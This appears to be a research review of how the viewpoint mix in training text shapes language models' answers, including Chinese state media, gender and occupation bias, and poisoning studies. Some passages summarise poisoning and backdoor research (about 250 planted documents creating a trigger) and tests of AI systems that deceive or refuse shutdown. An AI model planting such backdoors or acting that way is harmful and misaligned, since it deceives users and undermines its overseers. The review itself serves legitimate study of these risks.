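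The claim that changing the training text changes what a model says is the one that transfers best to opinions. Deleting documents, evening out the frequency of names and changing the mix of sentence forms all had this effect, and the same training objective applies to political text. The grammar results also suggest a test. If a developer doubled the texts on both sides of a tariff dispute, the model should learn more about the arguments but endorse each side about as often as before. If the two sides started equal and the developer doubled only one, that side's share would rise to 67%, and the model should endorse it more often.

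## Does adding text that favours one view change what a model says?

A model's answers can match the views in its training text for several reasons, so a better test is to change the text and see whether the answers change. Most researchers have done this with continued pretraining, but a few have trained models from scratch on different amounts of one kind of text.

In an early experiment, Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pretraining of older language models on partisan news and forum text (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023). *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that pretrained models reflect the political biases of their training text and carry them into tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation. Training on text chosen for its slant can show that a model picks up the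 slant, but not how much slanted text ordinary corpora contain or whether that amount affects the chatbots people use.

### State-coordinated text in web corpora

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to fill both gaps with six studies, five of them about China. China's Publicity Department, a Communist Party body, issues scripts that newspapers print as news. Earlier work had traced 530,694 newspaper articles to such scripts. The researchers combined those articles with 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping, and called the collection state-coordinated media.

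The first study searched for this text in CulturaX, an open multilingual web corpus with about 189 million Chinese documents. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cutoff. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one text was copied from the other or both were copied from a common source, and the other assistant put the figure at 95%. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the name.

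The denominators of these rates include documents that take no side, so the rates don't measure each viewpoint's share. If only half of the documents naming a leader expressed an opinion of him and 24% matched state-coordinated text, that text could have supplied up to 48% of the opinions. However, most matching documents share only some passages with a state-coordinated article, and the rest of the page may be about something else. The rates also don't measure the effect of censorship, which raises the favorable share by removing criticism rather than adding text.

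Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked all those sites would still train on most of the matching text, because it has spread to other parts of the web.

Commercial developers don't publish their corpora, so the second study tested whether their models had memorized state-coordinated text. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of that text, gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each, and counted how often the models produced a near copy of the rest. The rate ranged from 3% to almost 10%, at least as high as for phrases common elsewhere in CulturaX. The openings of the state phrases had more varied continuations in CulturaX than those of the comparison phrases, so the state phrases weren't easier to guess. The models had therefore probably trained on state-coordinated text, but memorization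 doesn't show what share of their Chinese training text it made up.

### Adding scripted news to Llama 2

The third study tested the effect of the text directly. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had trained on very little Chinese. One version trained on scripted news. A second trained on state-controlled but unscripted newspaper articles, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. A third trained on Chinese web documents from CulturaX, after the researchers removed any that resembled state-coordinated text.

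The researchers trained each version on 64,000 examples and saved a copy after every 6,400. They fine-tuned every copy on the same instructions, nearly all in English, so that it could answer questions. They then asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original Llama 2, which had received the same fine-tuning, and chose the answer more favorable to China's government.

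When the new model had been trained on 6,400 scripted examples, GPT-4o chose its answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Each example held at most 512 tokens, so the added text came to at most 3.3 million tokens, or about three millionths of a trillion-token corpus. In their summary, Waight and colleagues report that scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then general Chinese text.

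For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on CulturaX both answered that it is. The model trained on unscripted news answered that it isn't and described the system as a hybrid. The model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

The figure of almost 80% shows the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose the original model favors the government in 30 of 100 answers. One new version makes 80 answers slightly warmer and 20 slightly cooler, without changing which side any answer takes. It wins 80 comparisons, but its endorsement rate is still 30%. Another version reverses 60 of the 70 critical answers and leaves the other 40 answers unchanged. It wins the 60 comparisons with reversed answers and, by chance, about half of the other 40, so it also wins about 80, but its endorsement rate rises to 90%.

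Waight and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge separately whether each answer was positive about China. This measure is closer to an endorsement rate, and scripted news again had a larger effect than the other two kinds of text. But we don't know what share of Llama 2's original Chinese text expressed a positive view of China, so we can't tell whether the share of positive answers changed by more or less than the share of positive text.

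Ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favorable, so the scripts can't explain the whole shift. People who write in Chinese may view China more favorably than people who write in English, and censorship may have removed some of the criticism from the Chinese web. The judge may also prefer the more fluent Chinese of a model that has trained on more of it. Asked whether local elections are fair, the original model said they were, to a certain extent. The CulturaX version said they were fair and just, and falsely added that China has a multi-party system.

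The difference between the scripted and unscripted news versions is a better estimate of the scripts' effect. It is still imperfect, because the researchers matched articles on categories as broad as "business and finance". Scripted articles may be about national leaders more often than the articles they were paired with, so some of the difference could come from subject matter.

The result held in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and when the researchers restricted how much of Llama 2 the training could change. Translating the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese made the effect smaller. The effect also carried over to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean. These share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles. This fits the prediction that a model expresses a view in proportion to how common the view is in contexts like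 the question, since the language of a question is a large part of its context.

### The same question in two languages

The researchers couldn't change how commercial models were trained, but they could test them by asking the same question in Chinese and in English. If Chinese training text is more favorable to China's government than English text is, a model should answer more favorably in Chinese.

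In the fourth study, nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to an English prompt. The researchers had translated both answers into the same language so that the assistants couldn't tell which prompt each came from. On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, but they tended to favor the Chinese-prompted answer on some of those questions and the English-prompted one on others.

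The researchers extended the test to four models, using a language model as the judge. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The effect doesn't seem to disappear in larger models, although these figures are again counts of comparisons won. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese.

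The fifth study repeated the test with real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern. Of these questions, 822 came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers estimated that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in that collection were about Chinese politics. In nearly half of those, users asked the model to write something, such as a school essay.

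A gap between Chinese and English answers could exist without any state influence, since patriotic writers would produce it too. The sixth study therefore compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The researchers asked four commercial models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with an index of press freedom. National-language answers were more favorable than English ones in countries with less press freedom, but about equally or slightly less favorable in the countries with the freest press.

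The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. It did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so these languages don't make models praise every government more. But only 10 of the 37 countries fell into the two categories with the least press freedom, and such countries differ from freer ones in many other ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six studies together.

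That argument is reasonable, but most of the evidence for causation comes from the Llama experiment, the only one of the six studies that changed the text. The others show that similar text is in web corpora and that commercial models behave as if it had affected them. The commercial models were also old by the time the study appeared, with some answers dating from 2023. The researchers have since added replications with newer models to their project page.

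### How much web text comes from state media?

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a much wider count. They searched FineWeb, a large web corpus for training language models, for pages from state-owned or state-funded media websites, and found 118 million articles from 136 countries. They labeled each outlet as either editorially independent, like the BBC, or controlled. The last column of the table is the product of their two figures.

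| Language | Pages from state media | Of those, from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

State media made up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages and 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in each English crawl. A few states' outlets can dominate Uyghur text about politics because there is so little other Uyghur text online. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence in this situation, where training text contains little of a language and most of its speakers live in one country.

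The 0.2% figure for Chinese and the 1.64% match rate in CulturaX measure different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the websites of state outlets, while Waight and colleagues counted copied passages wherever they appeared. Known government and news sites supplied 12% of the matching documents, and 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The agreement is probably partly luck, since the corpora and lists of sites differ, but it shows that a search by website can miss most of the copied text.

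Even a complete count of controlled outlets wouldn't show what share of the text favours a given view, because two states that control their media may take opposite sides. Li and colleagues' controlled category includes both Russian state media and Voice of America, which the US government funds. They moved the American outlets into that category because their classification changed in 2025.

Between 2013 and 2025, controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93% of the state media pages in English crawls. With the classification from 2022, the rise is from 33% to 82%. Much of the increase came in late 2024, and Li and colleagues attribute it to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. The training data of a model built on the newer crawls would contain relatively more controlled news, even if controlled outlets published no more than before. Li and colleagues trained no models on these articles,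 so their count shows where an effect is plausible but doesn't measure one.

### Adding text from the start of pretraining

Continued pretraining starts from a model that has already learned from another corpus. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, avoided this by training models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They studied views about AI. The web contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to shut down, and they asked whether training on such text makes a model more likely to choose similar actions.

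Researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary text. For the second, they removed most of the text about AI, replacing 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of training. They trained the third and fourth on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents. The documents for the third described AI systems that behaved well in difficult situations, and those for the fourth described AI systems that behaved badly.

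The test put the model in the role of an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. For 2,671 of the situations, the researchers had written documents about similar ones, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per situation. They wrote none for the other 1,503, to check whether any effect would extend beyond the situations in the documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

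| Training text | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus 1% on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate by 36 points, while adding the same amount about badly behaved AI raised it by only 6 points and had no effect on the other questions. Removing nearly a tenth of the documents changed the rate less than adding 1% about well-behaved AI.

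These results are hard to reconcile with proportional inheritance. Suppose 45% of the texts in the ordinary corpus about AI systems facing such choices described harmful choices. To bring that share down to 9%, the researchers would have had to add four examples of good behaviour for every existing text. Adding the same number of examples of bad behaviour would have raised the share to (0.45 + 4)/5, or 89%, but the model chose the harmful action only 51% of the time.

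One reason may be that the starting rate of 45% didn't reflect the corpus at all. With two possible actions, a model that couldn't follow the situation would choose the harmful one about half the time, so the ordinary model may have been partly guessing. The documents about good behavior might have given it an easy rule to apply, such as choosing whatever keeps humans in control, while those about bad behavior gave it nothing as clear. It is also unclear how reliable the 6-point rise is, because the study's error bars cover different wordings of the questions but not repeated training runs.

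The test also measured what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which is different from a view on taxes or migration. The added text described AI systems and the prompt told the model that it was one, whereas a political essay doesn't link its author to the model in this way. The documents also stated the behavior openly, though models can pick up views from text that never states them. Still, this is strong evidence that a small amount of text present throughout pretraining can change what a base model chooses. The differences shrank after post-training but did not disappear.

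### Number of texts or share of texts?

Tice and colleagues tested only one amount of added text, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested three in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, using models trained from scratch on web text. The added text favored one of two well-known competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. The test measured how often the model gave a new sentence favoring that company a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped.

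Without the added text, the largest model tested, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the chosen company 52.5% of the time. The rate was 63.7% when the added text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, 71.2% at 0.01%, and 71.5% at 0.1%. The first 0.001% therefore raised the rate by 11.2 percentage points, while increasing the share from 0.001% to 0.1% raised it by only another 7.8. Most of this preference disappeared after fine-tuning.

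The results for the smaller models allow a comparison between the effect of the amount of added text and the effect of its share of the training data. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant far more added text for a larger model. The table shows the number of added tokens for two of the models, estimated from this ratio. Gains are in percentage points over a model of the same size trained without the added text.

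| Share of training tokens | Added tokens, 65M model | Gain | Added tokens, 709M model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 28 million | 20.7 |

When the added text made up the same share of the training data, the larger model usually changed much more than the smaller one. When the number of added tokens was about the same, the two models changed by similar amounts: 9.5 and 11.1 points for roughly 270,000 tokens, and 18.6 and 17.6 points for roughly 2.7 million. The number of added tokens therefore predicts the gain better than their share does. This doesn't prove that the number of tokens causes the gain, because the larger model may also learn more from each text. The test was also small, with 20 new sentences for each pair of companies.

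Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme result in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied backdoors, hidden behaviors that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens and found that a nearly constant number of planted documents was enough to create a backdoor. Graf and colleagues give that number as 250. The largest corpus was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the sufficient share of planted text fell by about the same factor.

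The finding that 250 documents can teach a model a trigger doesn't contradict the idea that a model matches shares within a context. Viewpoint share would hardly matter if 250 documents could change a model's politics in the same way, but a trigger, unlike a view, has little competing text. It appears in the planted documents and almost nowhere else, so the planted behavior follows it nearly 100% of the time, whether the rest of the corpus has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. The model only needs enough examples to learn the connection, and unrelated text about football or tax law does little to weaken it.

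When a corpus already contains many documents on an issue, adding a few barely changes the share that supports a given view. A corpus of 100 million documents like those in RefinedWeb would have about 145,000 that support restrictive financial policy and 355,000 that oppose it. Adding 250 supporting documents would raise their share from 29% to 29.04%. Raising it to 50% would require adding about 210,000.

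The comparison of companies probably lies between these cases. Boeing and Airbus are both common in web text, but few texts may say outright which is better. If the added texts made up nearly all of the texts that do, even at the lowest dose, then the viewpoint share was close to 100% at every dose and only the number of added texts varied. That would explain why the number predicted the gains so well. It would also mean that a share near 100% produced a preference of only about 70%, though a model choosing between two company names also draws on everything else it has learned about them.

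The evidence on facts suggested that total count matters mainly for obscure subjects. If the same is true of opinions, a few hundred documents should change what a model says about a new politician or a small firm, much as they can teach it a trigger, but should barely change what it says about abortion. No study has tested this by adding the same number of texts to issues with different amounts of existing text.

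### Text added late

In the Llama experiment, the scripted news was the last Chinese text the model trained on, and that stage included no text arguing against it. Each batch shifts a model toward the proportions in that batch, so text at the end of training can have more influence than its share of the whole corpus suggests.

In a rough example with invented numbers, each training batch closes a thousandth of the gap between a model's endorsement rate for a proposal and the share of supportive texts in the batch. The model trains on a million batches in which 30% of the texts on the issue support the proposal, and its endorsement rate reaches 30%. It then trains on 1,000 batches in which every text supports the proposal. Its endorsement rate rises to 74%, although the share of supportive texts across all the batches is only 30.07%. If the one-sided batches had come first, the million that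 followed would have erased their effect.

Real models don't forget this neatly, but there is some evidence that text seen later in training has more influence. Waight and colleagues cite research showing that models memorize more of this later text, and they warn that their own experiment may overstate the effect of state media for this reason. Tice and colleagues report that adding documents about well-behaved AI only in the last tenth of base-model training produced most of the benefit. If those documents again made up about 1% of the text in that stage, they were only about 0.1% of all the model's training text.

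The influence of late text also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the model. Developers usually lower it during training, which protects what the model has already learned. Tice and colleagues raised it again for the final stage, and Waight and colleagues kept it constant during their added training. Both choices give late text more influence than it would have at the end of a run, after the learning rate had fallen almost to zero.

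A change made late in training may also be easier to undo. Tice and colleagues cite research in which models resisted further training and tended to return to behavior they had learned in pretraining. If political views work the same way, a model trained on 6,400 scripted articles might lose much of its new favorability after a few million tokens of ordinary Chinese text. Researchers could check this with little compute by continuing the Llama experiment with such text and asking the same 144 questions again.

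## Is a skew in the data passed on unchanged, enlarged or reduced?

Adding text can change a model's answers, but such experiments don't show what happens to the many views a corpus already contains. To find out, researchers need to compare issues on which the text is nearly balanced with issues on which it is lopsided, and measure how much the model's answers change for a given change in the balance of the text.

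### Fitting a line

For each issue, let s be the share of texts on the left-wing side and e the fraction of the model's answers that support that side, leaving out answers that take no side. Then fit a straight line across the issues on the log-odds scale:

log(e / (1 − e)) = a + b × log(s / (1 − s))

When a = 0, the model repeats each view in proportion to its share if the slope b is 1, amplifies the skew if b is above 1, and dampens it if b is between 0 and 1. The table shows the effect of three slopes on three shares.

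| Share of texts | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 55% | 60% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 84% |

The correlation between shares and answers is above 0.99 in every column, whatever the slope.

The constant a measures a tilt that doesn't depend on the issue. With b = 1 and a = 0.4, a model takes the left-wing side in 60% of its answers when the texts are evenly split, in 78% when the left-wing share is 70%, and in 39% when it is 30%. Post-training could add such a tilt without changing how the model ranks the issues. When a isn't 0 and b isn't 1, the endorsement rate equals the share at only one point, where the log-odds of the share equal a/(1 − b). The imaginary model from the start of this report, which endorsed views with shares of 30%, 50% and 70% at rates of 60%, 65% and 70%, has a slope b of about 0.26 and a tilt a of about 0.62, and its rate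 equals the share on the third issue.

As with the correlations, every issue has to be coded in the same political direction, or a constant political tilt can look like a slope. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem because their log-odds are infinite. One common fix is to add half an answer to each side's count before calculating the rate. A straight line would also describe a threshold badly, because the points would form a step.

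Studies of gender and occupation have used simpler measures. Thaler and colleagues averaged the change in women's share between the training text and the model's output. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, averaged the change in how far that share was from 50%. Here are both measures for three invented models and two issues, with shares of 30% and 70%.

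| Model's rates | Average change | Average change in distance from 50% | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% and 84% | 0 | +14 points | 0 | 2 |
| 40% and 60% | 0 | −10 points | 0 | 0.5 |
| 49% and 84% | +16.5 points | −2.5 points | 0.8 | 1 |

The average change doesn't show the amplification in the first row or the dampening in the second. The distance measure shows both, but it also shows slight dampening in the third row, where the model has moved left on both issues by the same amount in log-odds.

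### Occupations in Dolma and OLMo

Thaler and colleagues retrieved up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each of their 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. They gave OLMo's base model 23 unfinished sentences about each occupation, such as "The [occupation] went to", and sampled 50 continuations of each sentence under each of four decoding settings. The base model and the two post-trained versions together generated over 3 million texts. The researchers counted a text only if all its gendered words referred to the same gender.

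The amplification score is women's share of the model's texts minus their share in Dolma, averaged over occupations. It was −8.5 points for the base model, +10.5 after supervised fine-tuning and +27.1 after preference training.

The study's abstract says the model amplifies the bias in its data, yet under the study's formula a negative figure means "de-amplification". Both descriptions fit, because the formula measures the association with women, and Dolma associates most occupations with men. When women's share falls further below half, the figure is negative but the bias toward men grows. The formula is more confusing for the post-trained versions. In the life and social sciences, women's share rose from about 26% in Dolma to about 78% after preference training. By the formula, this is an amplification of 52 points, but the distance from an even split barely changed, and the skew is now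 toward women.

The base model's effect is modest, and the study's introduction calls it slight. A rough fit to the scores for 22 occupational sectors gives b ≈ 1.3 (95% interval about 1.1 to 1.5) and a ≈ −0.1. With these values, a 25% share of women becomes 17% and an even split becomes 47%. In the published scores, women's share fell by 16 points in farming, fishing and forestry and by 14 in installation and repair. It rose only in cleaning, by 3 points.

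Even this slope may be too steep, because the researchers counted words in the corpus but whole texts in the output. Suppose that 60 of 100 texts mention only men, 20 mention only women and 20 mention both equally, and that every text has the same number of gendered words. Women then account for 30% of the gendered words, but texts about women make up only 25% of the 80 that remain once the mixed texts are discarded. This difference alone multiplies the log-odds by 1.3, so a model that copied its corpus perfectly could produce the slope in the sector figures. The real effect depends on how often texts mention both genders.

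Thaler and colleagues compared plain sampling at temperature 1 with a temperature of 0.7 and with two methods that drop unlikely tokens. In a regression, the decoding setting and type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variance in women's share. A lower temperature should sharpen any preference, but even a sizable effect could explain little of the variance, because most of the variance comes from differences between occupations. If women's share varies between occupations with a standard deviation of 20 points, and one of the four settings lowers it by 7 points everywhere, the setting explains only about 2% of the variance. The regression shows that decoding doesn't create the pattern, but it doesn't rule out an effect nearly as large as the amplification itself.

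The base model and the post-trained versions also received different kinds of prompt, which could explain part of the gap between them. Prompt differences can't explain the gap of nearly 17 points between the two post-trained versions, because those answered the same questions. *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2023), an older study of models that combine images and text, also suggests measuring each stage separately. It found that amplification in pretraining did not predict amplification after fine-tuning. However, its pretraining measure took only the gender of the model's most probable word, which can make a slight preference look unanimous.

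### How mismatched prompts create amplification

The clearest warning about such comparisons comes from Seshadri and colleagues' study of Stable Diffusion, an early open image generator trained on captioned images from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic". A classifier labeled the person in each image as male or female, and the researchers compared the result with 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. On average, the gender split in the generated images was 12.6 percentage points further from even than in the training images.

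Fitting the log-odds line to their figures for the first prompt gives a slope of about 2.1 over 60 occupations. The fit leaves out the other two, nurse and dietitian, because their generated images showed only women. Unlike the researchers' average, it includes occupations whose majority gender switched, such as surgeon, which went from 30% women in the training images to 83% in the generated ones.

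However, about 60% of the captions stated a gender, through a word, a pronoun or a name, while the prompts never did. People are also more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected, and captions stated it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Women made up 17.6% of all mechanics in the training sample, but only about 9% of those whose captions didn't state a gender. The prompts resemble those captions, so 9% is the fairer figure to compare with the model's output.

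Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions and prompts that were more alike.

| What they compared | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Prompts with all captions that name the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Prompts with captions that state no gender | 8.7 |
| Prompts with the 500 most similar captions | 6.8 |
| Prompts with similar captions that state no gender | 4.4 |
| Captions, used as prompts, with their own images | 0.7 |
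| The same, only captions that state no gender | 2.1 |

About two thirds of the original amplification disappeared once the captions resembled the prompts. The 0.7 in the fifth row slightly understates the amplification, because a caption like "female mechanic" specifies the gender, and the model drew the stated gender 98% of the time. The last row avoids this problem, and the amplification there is still only 2.1 points.

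The remaining amplification depended on the prompt. With both restrictions, it was 1.1 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.7 points for "A portrait photo of". The share of women among the generated mechanics was below 2% for three of the prompts and 35% for "A photo of a mechanic at work". A single slope can't describe a model whose output varies this much with the wording of the prompt.

### Does the objection apply to text?

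The same point applies to the occupation study. Thaler and colleagues counted every sentence in Dolma that combined an occupation with a gendered word, so "a woman engineer" added to women's share, but none of their unfinished sentences stated a gender. If writers mark the unexpected gender in prose as often as they do in captions, a model that matched the unmarked sentences would seem to amplify the bias toward men. Together with the difference in counting, this makes me doubt that OLMo's base model added a skew of its own.

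Political writers sometimes signal their side early, with phrases such as "as a conservative". Suppose that 70% of the texts on an issue take the left-wing side, and that 20% of those announce a political identity early on, compared with 50% of the right-wing texts. Among the texts that announce nothing, the left-wing share is 56 out of 71, or 79%. A neutral question resembles these texts, so a model that matched them exactly would take the left-wing side 79% of the time. Compared with the overall share of 70%, it would appear to enlarge the skew, with a slope of about 1.6. If left-wing writers announced their identity more often than right-wing writers, the model would appear to reduce the skew.

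The best check would copy the last two rows of the image experiment. Researchers could take documents from a corpus, cut each one off where the author's side becomes clear, let a base model continue it, and compare the stances of the continuations and the original endings. The prompts would be a fair sample of the contexts in which authors in the corpus take sides. The result would show whether the model adds a skew of its own, but not how it answers a bare question from a user, because that depends on which contexts the question resembles.

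### Looking for a slope in political data

The eight policy issues are the best available material, but they don't yet yield a slope. Ceron and colleagues give the number of supporting and opposing documents for each issue in a table and plot the models' stance scores in a chart, along with correlations. Getting a slope from a correlation r also takes the spread of both sets of scores:

slope = r × (spread of the model's scores / spread of the corpus's scores)

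where spread means the standard deviation. OLMo 3's base model has a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3. If its scores were half as spread out as the corpus's, the slope would be 0.46, and if they were twice as spread out, it would be 1.84. (These are slopes for scores, which behave much like log-odds when the shares aren't extreme.) The base models' stances were generally weak, which suggests dampening. A slope from the data of Xu and colleagues would depend on how they converted their average ratings.

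Publishing the models' scores would be of limited help because the eight left-wing shares in RefinedWeb range only from 54% to 79%. If a model's answers scattered around the line by 0.3 in log-odds, or about 7 percentage points near an even split, the 95% interval for the slope would extend about 0.64 either way, so a measured slope of 1 would be compatible with anything from strong dampening to strong amplification.

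The right-wing view is not the more common one on any of the issues, which also makes the slope hard to separate from the tilt. A model with b = 0.5 and a = 0.38 would take the left-wing side in 61% of its answers on the most balanced issue and 74% on the most lopsided. An exactly proportional model would do so in 54% and 79%. A change in question wording could hide differences that small. Issues on which most of the text is right-wing would separate the two explanations much better than more issues of the same kind.

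Classifier errors affect the line in different ways:

- A classifier that misses more left-wing than right-wing texts changes the tilt and leaves the slope alone. At the recall rates for news articles, every measured share is too low by log(0.75/0.59), or 0.24 in log-odds, so a perfectly proportional model appears to have a left-wing tilt of 0.24.
- Labels that point to the wrong side pull measured shares toward 50% and make the slope too steep. If 10% of labels were reversed, true shares of 54% and 79% would come out as 53% and 73%, and a proportional model would seem to have a slope of 1.3.
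- Errors that vary from issue to issue add noise to the shares and make the slope too shallow. An error of 0.2 in log-odds per issue, which is plausible given how much the classifier's precision varied, would reduce a slope of 1 to about 0.8.

Under these assumptions, a measured slope between about 0.8 and 1.3 would not be evidence against proportional inheritance, even before allowing for the small number of issues. A slope of 2 or 0.3 would be harder to reconcile with proportional inheritance.

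### Larger models lean further

Some studies have compared the political lean of models of different sizes without measuring any training text. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested popular models on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice tool that scores how closely a person's views match each party's positions. The models leaned toward left-wing parties, and the larger models leaned most strongly. The language of the questions also affected the result.

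*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) compared the sentiment that models assign to politicians of different parties. In Arabic, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was significantly negative about far-right politicians, but the 8-billion-parameter version was not. In English, the larger model also showed wider differences between political camps. The study suggests that larger models may absorb more of the implicit patterns in their training text.

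If two models learned from the same text and one leans further than the other, at most one of them can be repeating the views in proportion to their share of the text, and it could be either. A small model that misunderstands 40% of the questions and answers those at random will turn a 70% share into 62%, a slope of about 0.6 at that share. A larger model that understands every question would then lean further just by matching the 70%. But small models could instead be roughly proportional, with larger ones exaggerating the skew. The difference in lean fits both explanations, and in assistants, post-training may also have had a stronger effect on the larger model.

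The Pythia models could help distinguish between them, since every size was trained on the same text, the Pile. Researchers already have the share of each viewpoint in the Pile for eight issues. They would still need to measure the probabilities each model gives to a supporting and an opposing continuation, which avoids invalid answers, and fit a slope relating those probabilities to the shares for each model size. If the slope rose toward 1 with size and stopped there, larger models would be copying the text more faithfully. If it kept rising past 1 by more than classifier errors could explain, they would be amplifying the skew.

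## What besides frequency decides which view a model expresses?

A view that is common in a corpus may have other advantages, such as better-known sources or more careful prose, so a model may express it for reasons other than its frequency. Researchers can separate these influences from frequency by training a model on rival claims that appear equally often.

### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

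Krestnikov did this with mathematics. The main training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, worked out step by step. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one version the errors were random, so 6x + 15 − 4x might be simplified to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, all the errors in each type of problem followed a single false rule, such as always turning a(b + c) into ab + c.

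Krestnikov then measured how a trained model divided its probability between the right answer and the wrong ones:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(wrong))

The sum covers every wrong answer the error-generating program could have produced, an average of 12 per problem for random errors. For each problem, only one of these appeared in the training text, so a model that exactly reproduced the frequencies would score 50% however many wrong answers were possible.

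When the wrong answers were random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right answer a 59.0% share. On a second corpus, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the share was 59.4%. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored between 54.5% and 56.8% on problems they hadn't trained on. Right answers had a modest advantage that frequency can't explain.

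Smaller models scored below 50% on the main corpus, and the smallest, with 3.5 million parameters, scored 18.6%. These models gave some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their low scores don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test, a model of the smallest size scored only 64.1% out of a possible 100%, even after training on text with no errors.

Right answers had no advantage over the consistent false rules at any model size. Their share was slightly below half, partly because the false solutions were a little shorter and models tend to give shorter answers more probability. Among answers of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%, and within a percentage point of 50% in models with 418 million parameters or more.

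Krestnikov changed names in Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text again showed no preference for the true version.

One exception was a consistent rule that changed only the first multiplication in a calculation and left the remaining steps correct. The right answer's share against this rule was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so we don't know exactly which consistent errors a model will fail to filter out.

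### Why pairwise tests overstate the preference

Many studies compare the right answer with a single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 50% and divides the rest equally among 12 wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 4%, so the right answer gets 92% of the probability in a comparison with any one of them, although the model has no preference for being right. These are Krestnikov's results at 86 million parameters under three measures:

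| Measure | Result | Excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Share against every possible wrong answer | 59.0% | 9.0 points |
| Share against the one wrong answer in the corpus | 77.6% | 27.6 points |
| How often the right answer beats that wrong answer | 87.4% | 37.4 points |

The pairwise measures make the preference look three to four times as large as it is.

Krestnikov had proposed that training favors whatever is easiest to compress, so a set of several false rules should lose to the truth more often than a single false rule. An earlier version of the study seemed to confirm this, because the right answer beat the wrong one in 79% of pairs with two false rules, up from 47% with one. But the right answer's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule had only split the wrong answers' probability in two, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

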